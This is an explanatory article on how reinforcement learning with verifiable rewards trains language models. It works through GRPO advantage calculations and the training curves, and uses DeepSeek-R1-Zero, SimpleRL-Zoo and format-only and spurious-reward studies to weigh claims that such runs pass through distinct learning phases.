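# Phases within reinforcement learning runs on verifiable rewards in language models

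## How a training run works and what counts as a phase

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model practises on problems that a computer program can grade. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm updates the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. The usual subjects are mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The success of OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 made the method a standard part of building models that reason at length before they answer.

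Researchers who follow these runs step by step often report that the model learns in phases, first picking up the answer format, then becoming reliable at low-level steps such as arithmetic, and later getting better at planning a solution. These reports are based on different models, algorithms and measurements, and some runs show another order or no phases. To judge them, a reader needs to know what happens in a single update and what the plotted curves measure.

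### One problem through one update

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Training starts from the base model, which is the model before the reinforcement learning run. The trainer samples a group of complete answers from it, often eight. Each complete answer is called a rollout.

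A program called the answer extractor then looks for the final answer in each rollout. A common convention is for the model to put its answer inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box, so that a simple pattern search can find it. The reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals 77 and 0 otherwise. The eight rollouts below are invented, but the numbers are what the algorithm would compute from them.

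| What the rollout does | Extracted answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the eight primes correctly (two rollouts) | 77 | 1 | +1.73 each |
| Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Counts 9 as a prime | 86 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Slips in the addition | 67 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reaches 77 but writes it in a sentence, with no box | none | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hits the length limit halfway through the sum | none | 0 | −0.58 |

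The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the runs in this field. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The advantage of rollout i is

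A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this form throughout. With k = 2 and G = 8, the standard deviation is √12/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Correct rollouts get larger advantages when they are rarer. A single correct rollout in eight would get +2.65, while seven correct rollouts would get +0.38 each.

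GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). The update raises the probability of each token in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for each token in the six wrong ones. The rollout that counted 1 as a prime may have added everything else correctly, but the update makes those correct additions less likely along with the mistake. Over many groups, however, steps that appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones become more likely on balance.

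A clip stops the update from pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved more than a set fraction, usually 20%, from its value at sampling time. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training system built on a modified GRPO, points out that this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A rare opening move, such as the first word of an unusual approach, can therefore take many rounds to become common even if it is always rewarded. When a behaviour appears late in a run, the clip may be part of the reason.

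The reward treats very different failures the same. In the table, the rollout that reached 77 without a box gets the same advantage, −0.58, as the one that confuses primes with odd numbers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, *Tulu 3* instead took the last number in the response as the answer. Under that rule, the unboxed 77 counts as correct, so the group has three correct rollouts and this one's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29. Whether there is any format to learn in a run therefore depends on the checking program as much as on the model.

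The other is that a group provides no learning signal when its rollouts are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 10% at p = 0.25 and 66% at p = 0.05. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the unanimous share at 44% for groups of eight. As the model improves, some problems become too easy to provide a signal, while others begin to provide one because the model now solves them occasionally. The set of problems that drives the updates therefore changes during a run, even if the training data stays the same.

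A real run repeats all this on large batches. In each round of sampling, *DAPO* used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each and made 16 parameter updates, while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per problem and made one update. "Step 100" can therefore mean very different amounts of training in different papers, so phase boundaries given as step numbers are not directly comparable.

### The curves in which phases are read

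**Reward** is the average score of the rollouts on the training problems. A rising reward shows little more than that the model is getting better at collecting the reward. RLVR repeats the same problems many times, about 13 in the *Tulu 3* experiments on GSM8K and, according to Lambert, hundreds or thousands in some settings. *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often has little correlation with accuracy on unseen problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs on small hardware, describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

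**Held-out accuracy**, the share of unseen problems that the model gets right, is the better guide to whether training is helping, but it is noisy. The AIME 2024 competition set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *DAPO* averages accuracy over 32 repeats of the set, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from having so few problems. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five benchmarks. The model averaged 33.1% with the bare question as the prompt and 7.9% with the question wrapped in the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Training brought the model to roughly 40% from either start. A steep early climb from 7.9% is therefore mostly a recovery of ability that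 the template had suppressed.

**Response length** is the average number of tokens in a rollout. Rising length can be a sign of deeper reasoning, as people often assume, but GRPO itself produces some of the rise. The original formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer with advantage −0.58 is penalised by 0.0029 per token at 200 tokens but only 0.00029 per token at 2,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO. In their comparison, length under plain GRPO kept growing after the reward had slowed down, while Dr. GRPO limited that growth. *DAPO* reports that length can also stagnate or fall for considerable stretches of a run. A change in the length curve is therefore not enough, without other evidence, to show a change in skill.

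**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and 2 means that it was on average as unsure as with a coin flip. A perplexity value is meaningful only for a specified text and model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to examine whether the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions, and concluded that it could. Researchers can also follow the perplexity of one kind of token through a run. Low perplexity shows that the text has become predictable to the model, but the text may still be wrong.

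**Token entropy** measures the same uncertainty before the model picks a token. It is higher when probability is spread more widely over the possible next tokens, and it is averaged over positions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. A falling curve means that the model is concentrating probability on fewer tokens, and a collapse means that its rollouts become nearly identical, which leads back to silent groups. But the direction of the curve is a poor marker of progress. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites work that attributes the gains from basic algorithms to the drop in entropy. *DAPO* found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance, once a looser upper clip (28% instead of 20%) had stopped the collapse. The average also barely moves when the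 model changes at the few points where a solution could go another way, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly forced.

**Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. A large k separates problems that the model solves rarely from those it never solves, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it had solved only rarely. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model beat its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In mathematics, pass@k can also count lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. The same team checked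 solutions with correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could still solve. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

### What counts as a phase

From here on, a phase means a stretch of a run in which one measurable quantity accounts for most of the change, followed by a stretch in which another does. The boundary is the step, or range of steps, at which the second quantity replaces the first as the main source of change. Four tests help distinguish strong evidence of a phase from a plot that only suggests one.

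An accuracy curve can show a plateau, a breakthrough and then saturation while the model learns a single thing throughout, because only the speed of learning changes. In the simplest case in Bay and Yearick, a model has one adjustable number θ, the log-odds of its chance p of solving one problem. For large groups, the average GRPO gradient for θ is √(p(1 − p)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. That rate is tiny near 0, largest at one half and tiny again near 1. With their corrections for groups of eight, p climbs about twenty times more slowly at 0.05 than at 0.5. Real models share parameters across problems and need not follow this formula, but a bend in the accuracy curve is weak evidence on its own that the model has begun to learn something different.

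Setting the rule for a phase boundary before looking at the results keeps researchers from choosing a boundary that fits their explanation. With six curves and hundreds of steps, there is nearly always a bend near the point where they expect one. For example, the rule could be that the format phase ends when 95% of rollouts contain an answer that the extractor can find. Researchers would mark that step before checking what accuracy did there.

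One test of a phase is whether it recurs across seeds and base models. A seed is the number that starts the random sampling, and runs that differ only in the seed can diverge. *DAPO* warns that small variations in data and settings can grow into large differences in outcome. The choice of base model may matter even more. Liu and colleagues note that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5 models, which answer questions readily without any template and may have seen question-and-answer text in pretraining. A pattern that recurs across several Qwen models could therefore still be specific to Qwen.

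One way to test an explanation for a trend in training is to alter the supposed cause and see whether the trend changes. Dr. GRPO changed the normalisation and response length grew more slowly, which is hard to explain if length grows purely because reasoning deepens. Phases can be tested the same way. If learning the format delays all other progress early in a run, then teaching it beforehand should shorten or remove the early phase.

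A phase can be descriptive or causal. A descriptive phase is a label for a stretch of the training curve, and it can be accurate and useful without explaining anything. A causal phase is a change in what limits progress. For example, unreliable execution may slow progress on planning until execution becomes reliable. The two kinds are easy to confuse because two skills that improve independently at different speeds produce much the same curves as two skills where one depends on the other. One way to tell them apart is to supply the early skill from the start. The later skill should then improve sooner if it depended on the early one, and at the same time as before if it didn't.

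The sequence of format, then procedural skill, then planning is pieced together from separate studies, none of which necessarily showed all three in one run. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes two stages and no format stage. Responses shrink and then lengthen, while the model quickly acquires small "atomic" skills and more slowly learns the planning that links them. A separate theoretical analysis offers a reason, which is that training first raises the probability of tokens the model already samples often and finds rarer, better ones late. The evidence for a format stage comes from other work, including a run that rewarded only format. Combining these findings into one sequence assumes that the turning points in response length, skill and token probabilities coincide within the same run.

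Planning behaviours that become more frequent late in a run are not necessarily new, and may not be what raises the score. *DAPO* reports that checking and reflecting on earlier steps was virtually absent early in training and emerged later, and gives sample responses as evidence. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition-style questions to a range of base models and found that nearly all of these models already self-reflected before any reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

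## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the effect of the length limit

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model that seemed to change its way of reasoning partway through training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the run in *DeepSeek-R1*, which came out as a preprint in January 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* that September. About four-fifths of the way through the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. The word "wait" became common at around the same time. The higher limit may therefore explain some of what looks like a phase boundary.

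### The run and its curves

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) beforehand. The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and ran test cases for programming problems. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag.

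Each step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the training questions, so each question appeared only once or twice. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain anything that happened late in the run.

Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from roughly 5 to 23 of the 30 problems. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several sampled answers. Some accounts give a lower final pass@1, such as the 71.0% in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which was written before the revision. Average response length on the training questions rose steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

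The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports accuracy by difficulty level on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. Late in the run, most of the room for improvement was in the hard problems, which also tend to need the longest answers.

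The supplement also tracks how often the model used ten reflective words chosen by three people ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"). The count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting value. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages.

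The main paper calls the sudden rise in "wait" an "aha moment", a phrase taken from a response by an intermediate version of the model. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stops to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then starts again. In the part of the response that the paper prints, the second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and gets the same equation. The example shows the model rechecking its work, but it doesn't show that this helped.

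The word counts are weaker evidence of a change in reasoning than they look, because they appear to be totals rather than rates (the vertical axis runs to 14,000 for the whole list and 1,400 for "wait") and the responses grew longer over the same period. A response five times as long will contain about five times as many uses of "but" even if the model reasons exactly as before. The count for "wait" is stronger evidence, because it stayed near zero for thousands of steps while length was already growing.

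### How a longer limit can look like a new skill

The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens afterward. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump in both performance and response length at that step to this change. The experimenters chose when this boundary occurred. If they had raised the limit at step 5,000, the jump would presumably have come then, or been smaller if few responses needed more than 32,768 tokens.

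In a hypothetical group of 16 rollouts for one hard problem, four finish with the right answer, four finish with a wrong one, and eight would reach the right answer, but only after 40,000 tokens. The old limit cuts those eight off before they give an answer, so the answer extractor finds nothing and they score 0, the same as the wrong ones. The table counts only the accuracy reward.

| Rollouts | Reward and advantage, limit 32,768 | Reward and advantage, limit 65,536 |
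|---|---|---|
| Four short and correct | 1, +1.73 | 1, +0.58 |
| Eight long, correct if they finish | 0, −0.58 | 1, +0.58 |
| Four wrong | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.73 |
| Mean reward of the group | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The mean reward triples although the model is the same. GRPO made every token in the long rollouts less likely under the old limit, including any useful checks, but makes those tokens more likely under the new one. A higher limit can therefore raise the curves immediately, because the model can finish answers it could already write, and then raise them further over the following steps, because training no longer discourages long answers. In R1-Zero, a truncated rollout could also lose the format reward if the cut came before the closing tag.

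The AIME curve may show only the slower of these effects. The evaluation set-up in the *Nature* supplement caps answers at 32,768 tokens. If DeepSeek also used that cap for the curve, the new training limit did not directly let the model finish more AIME answers, and the gain came from the updates that followed.

The higher limit may also explain part of the rise in "wait". Longer responses leave more room for the model to reconsider, and rollouts in which it does so are more likely than most to exceed a limit. The model already used the word occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, before the change, so the higher limit did not start the habit. Because "after step 8,000" is a rounded figure, the spikes could have begun shortly before the change or after it.

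Other features of the set-up are less likely explanations. A small penalty kept the trained model close to a frozen copy, the reference model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. One replacement fell at step 8,000, but there had been 19 before it. The clip, which limits how much a token's probability can grow in one round, can delay the rise of rare words, but it was probably too loose to matter. The paper gives no clip value for R1-Zero, but for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, DeepSeek set it to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, which allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold in one round.

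A second run with a constant length limit, or with the increase at a different step, would test the explanation directly. It would be expensive but not prohibitively so, since R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced the kind of self-reflective sentences that made R1-Zero famous. With R1-Zero's prompt template, some of the base model's answers contained "Aha", "wait" and statements that it would verify the problem. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the model stopped partway through to write that it was overthinking and should try again. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar finding of self-reflection at epoch 0 and concludes that the presence of reflection can't define an aha moment. The survey by Hu and colleagues adds some evidence from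 inside the models, citing work that found internal directions for backtracking in base models.

The habit probably came from the pretraining data. DeepSeek reports in the *Nature* supplement that it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. It also says the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces.

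The most thorough study of where the word comes from is recent. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" in the outputs of 120 models and checkpoints. Their counts are per thousand tokens, so longer responses do not inflate them. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of those runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per thousand tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The base scored so low partly because of the prompt template.)

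Training could make the word more common if the base model already used it. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, "wait" was rare after pretraining and rose to 4.03 per thousand tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. During reinforcement learning, its frequency rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. Kou and colleagues found no such growth when they trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rise therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the base model. R1-Zero fits this account if its base model rarely wrote "wait" and training made the word common. The late spike would then mark when a habit inherited from the base model spread.

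### The same recipe on ten base models

R1-Zero is one run from one base model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They used GRPO with the same hyperparameters for every model and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but gave four of the weaker models simpler prompts. They used GPT-4o to label each response to a set of olympiad problems for behaviours such as verification, backtracking and setting sub-goals.

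| Base model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Response length | Labelled behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Rises | Sub-goal setting grows four- to fivefold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Rises slowly | Common from the start, little change |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | From about 300 to over 1,200 tokens in 80 iterations | Verification and enumeration grow three- to fourfold |
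| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Rises | Verification and backtracking go from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Erratic, with many truncated responses | Rare throughout |

Accuracy rose in all ten models, and response length rose in all but Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The content of the added text varied a great deal. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that hit the length limit separately from the average length of those that stopped by themselves, so that truncation would not distort the results. For most models, fewer than 5% of responses hit the limit, so the growth was real. Mistral-7B hit it often, and the team found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its responses. A plot of average length alone would not distinguish such text from longer reasoning.

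The choice of problems could reverse the trend in response length. Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew longer during training on hard problems and shorter on the easiest set. Mistral-7B's responses also grew longer on hard problems, but its accuracy did not improve because so few of its answers earned a reward.

A strict format rule did similar damage to a weak model. In a separate comparison, Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that broke the required format, such as by leaving the answer outside a box. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. This may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one boxes the right answer, two box a wrong answer, and five have no box, though three of those five have the right answer. The rewards are 1 for the boxed right answer, 0 for each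 boxed wrong answer and −1 for each response without a box, which give advantages of +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71 respectively. GRPO then makes the boxed wrong answers more likely and the unboxed right ones less likely. A run with this reward can easily have an early stretch in which format accounts for most of the change, and that stretch would be a result of the experimenters' choice of reward. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, and the rule hurt it only later in training, when its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter.

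It is therefore risky to infer phases from a single run, because the results reflect the base model as much as the training. Someone who had trained only Qwen2.5-7B would conclude that reinforcement learning barely changes how a model reasons, while someone who had trained only Mistral-Small-24B would conclude that verification emerges from almost nothing.

The study also includes a rough test of whether a later skill depends on an earlier one. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Both versions started with higher accuracy than the base model without fine-tuning but levelled off lower, and they did less verification and backtracking. If the base model had lacked only basic competence, these behaviours should have appeared sooner after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning also taught the model to write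 short solutions, so the result is weak evidence against such a dependence.

Kou and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues disagree about how to measure reflection in Mistral-Small-24B, and the disagreement also matters for R1-Zero. Kou and colleagues tested the released SimpleRL-Zoo version of the model and found "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per thousand tokens, with no similar phrase such as "hold on" in its place. They also warn that automated judges can produce trends opposite to those human annotators find, which is a problem for behaviour counts made with GPT-4o. Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords are only weakly related to real reflection. An example in their paper partly supports this: the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, sees that it fails and looks for another, all without writing "wait". If models can check their work without the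 word, the step at which "wait" became common in R1-Zero may be a poor guide to when checking began.

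## A run rewarded only for format

Researchers can test the role of format more directly than the role of reflection, because they can reward format on its own. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model in two separate runs, one with a reward for right answers and one with a reward that checked only how the answer was written. Accuracy rose equally fast in both runs for about the first 15 steps. This is good evidence that the early gains did not depend on rewarding right answers. It is weaker evidence that the model was learning format, because the format reward also discourages repetition and overlong answers, and can change how a Qwen model works through a problem.

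### Three rewards for the same model

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics. The team trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems, and separately on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each step sampled eight rollouts for each of 128 problems and made one update. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

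The correctness reward was the usual 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The format-only reward was 1 if the response contained a box with valid mathematical content, which the team checked with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. A boxed 3/2 passes even if it is wrong, while an empty box or "x +* 2" fails.

The third reward added a bonus for length. If x is the response length divided by the maximum length, and p is a turning point that the team set to 0.5, the bonus is

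R = 1 − (1 − x/p)² for x ≤ p

R = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² for x > p

A well-formatted response gets this bonus on top of its format point, so it scores 1.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 2 at half, 1.5 at three quarters and 0 at the limit. A badly formatted response can score at most 0.

The format-only run is used to estimate how far the correctness run would have got if the checker had ignored the answers. In the group of eight rollouts for the sum of primes below 20, two boxed the right answer, four boxed a wrong one, one left a correct 77 unboxed and one hit the length limit. Under the format-only reward, all six boxed answers get an advantage of +0.58, including the four wrong ones, and the other two rollouts get −1.73. The update therefore does not directly favour 77 over 78. Any accuracy it adds must come from ability the model already had, or from habits common to well-formatted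 and correct responses.

A reward that ignores the answer can lower accuracy. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a scheduling task and rewarded only the first step of the solution, sorting the activities by finishing time. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer.

### The first 15 steps

On both training sets, the format-only curve stayed close to the correctness curve for about 15 steps, then hardly improved, even after 100 steps. Xin and colleagues write that the first 15 steps yield over 85% of the total improvement. A later passage can also be read to mean that format accounts for about 85% of the gain within those steps. The team gives no rule for placing the boundary at step 15, so the number is best taken as a rough reading of the curves.

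By step 15 the model had trained on at most 1,920 problems, or about 11% of DeepScaleR. That is very little practice for learning new mathematics, but it is enough to learn a habit that helps on every problem, because the updates from different problems all reinforce it. A better method for geometry helps only with geometry problems, so the model learns it more slowly.

The later stall occurs because all eight rollouts pass the format check in a growing share of groups, and those groups provide no signal. On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, 87.3% of the base model's sampled responses passed the check, against 96.3% after format-only training. If every problem had the same pass rate, all eight rollouts would pass in 34% of groups at the start and 74% at the end. The real shares are probably higher, since format failures tend to cluster on particular problems. The correctness reward still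 separates right from wrong answers in many of these groups.

### How much of the final gain format recovers

Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models, using DeepScaleR each time. The share of the gain that format alone recovers is

(format-only score − base score) / (correctness score − base score)

The scores below are averages over MATH500 and two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

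| Base model | Base | Format-only | Correctness | Share, three tests | Share, MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% | 95% |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% | 123% |
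| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% | 6% |

The three-test average is sensitive to a few AIME problems. It gives AIME, which has 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH500 problems. For OctoThinker, four AIME problems account for more than half of the gap between the format-only and correctness runs. On MATH500 alone, OctoThinker's results are much like those of the Qwen models, while format training barely improves Mathstral's score.

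The shares probably differ because some base models had more trouble than others producing a readable answer. DeepSeek-Math scored 1.0% on MATH500 before training, so almost any step towards a readable answer would have helped. The team used Qwen's prompt template for every model, which may have made the early phase longer for models from other families. But starting accuracy doesn't predict the share well. Mathstral and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both began at about 51% on MATH500, yet format-only training added 0.6 points to Mathstral's score and 21.8 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. The Qwen model must have had much more ability that its first answers didn't show.

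The 91% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits poorly with the paper's account, in which format-only training stalls and a significant divergence follows. The final gap is only 1.4 points, from ten problems on MATH500, about two on AMC and none on AIME. The format-only run did stall, but if 85% of the correctness run's 16.4-point gain came in the first 15 steps, that run gained only about 2.5 points afterward. OctoThinker and Mathstral have larger final gaps, 8.3 and 5.2 points, which leave more room for a second phase. But the paper's accuracy curves are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it is unclear whether the other models made their format gains first.

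Adding the length bonus raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 56.8, above the correctness run, though two AIME problems account for more than half of that lead. Xin and colleagues say that the format-and-length reward reaches over 90% of the performance of correctness training in every model family. They divide its final score by that of correctness training, so the ratio includes what the base model could already do. The untrained 72B model would already reach 87% by that measure. As a share of the gain from correctness training, the format-and-length reward recovers 78% for the 72B model, 85% for OctoThinker and 88% for Mathstral.

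### Repetition, truncation and greedy decoding

The main scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and can get trapped in a loop. Xin and colleagues found a great deal of repetition in MATH500 answers at the start of training, including stacked copies of the box command. They report repetition for two runs, the correctness run and the format-and-length run, and in both it was gone by step 15. The supposed format phase therefore coincides with the model learning to stop repeating itself.

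The team also tested models on MATH500 by sampling answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens. The greedy scores below are for models trained on MATH.

| MATH500 | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Sampled answers that pass the format check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.8% | 61.7% | 87.3% |
| Format-only | 72.8% | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Correctness | 73.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |

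Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raises the base model's score by 10.9 points without any training, about half of what correctness training appears to add under greedy decoding. With sampling, training only for format recovers 68% of the gain from correctness training, down from 99%, mostly because the base model starts from a higher score. Some of the early improvement in the main experiment therefore comes from the model learning to avoid loops that sampling would have largely prevented.

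The sampled scores also give the clearest evidence that format and correctness are separate gains. Assuming every correct answer also passed the format check, accuracy among well-formatted answers was 70.7% for the base model, 72.8% after format-only training and 77.9% after correctness training. Format-only training mostly produced more answers that the checker could read, while correctness training also made those answers more accurate. This split is rough because responses that fail the check are probably on harder problems. Re-scoring stored outputs would separate the two gains more directly.

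The team got nearly the same result without GRPO. Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted samples, right or wrong, brought sampled accuracy to 71.3%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with correct answers lowered it to 51.3%. The benefit seems to come from selecting among the model's own answers, which leaves its way of solving problems mostly unchanged.

Both rewards also push the model to box an answer before it reaches the length limit, so a format reward partly rewards responses short enough to finish. Average length fell for the first 30 steps under all three rewards. The team also tried adding an existing reward that grows with length to the correctness reward. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit and accuracy had dropped sharply.

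Qwen2.5 may have seen some of the older test problems in pretraining, which could inflate the gains from any reward. Xin and colleagues therefore tested three more sets that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) had found to be uncontaminated. The average score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with format-only training and to 16.3 with correctness training, so format-only training still achieved about 85% of the gain from correctness training. Contamination is unlikely to be the main explanation, although the starting scores are so low that fixing broken output probably accounts for part of the gain here too.

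### Format and random rewards compared

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same Qwen model on DeepScaleR with a more lenient format reward, which accepted any non-empty box. They also tried a reward for matching a known wrong answer and one that gave each response a 50% chance of a point regardless of content. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.4% by the following amounts.

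| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 29.1 |
| Known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

The format reward recovers 47% of the full gain here, compared with 74% for the random reward. At step 150, the format run was at 71.4% and the right-answer run at 78.2%, which gives a share of 76%. The format run evidently lost ground afterward, so the share depends heavily on when the researchers stop training. The random reward is a useful second control because it favours no format. If it produces large gains, a gain from the format reward need not have come from format either.

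Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python and then predicts its output without running it. The base model did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Under every reward except the random one, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Xin and colleagues used the same model and prompt, and the same 1,024 rollouts per round of sampling, so the format learning they describe may include a switch to code.

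Accuracy curves alone would not show such a switch. At step 150 the format run used code in 466 of 500 answers, but the right-answer run used it in only 237, because its use of code had risen and then fallen. Accuracy can rise in both runs for different reasons, which limits what a format-only control can prove.

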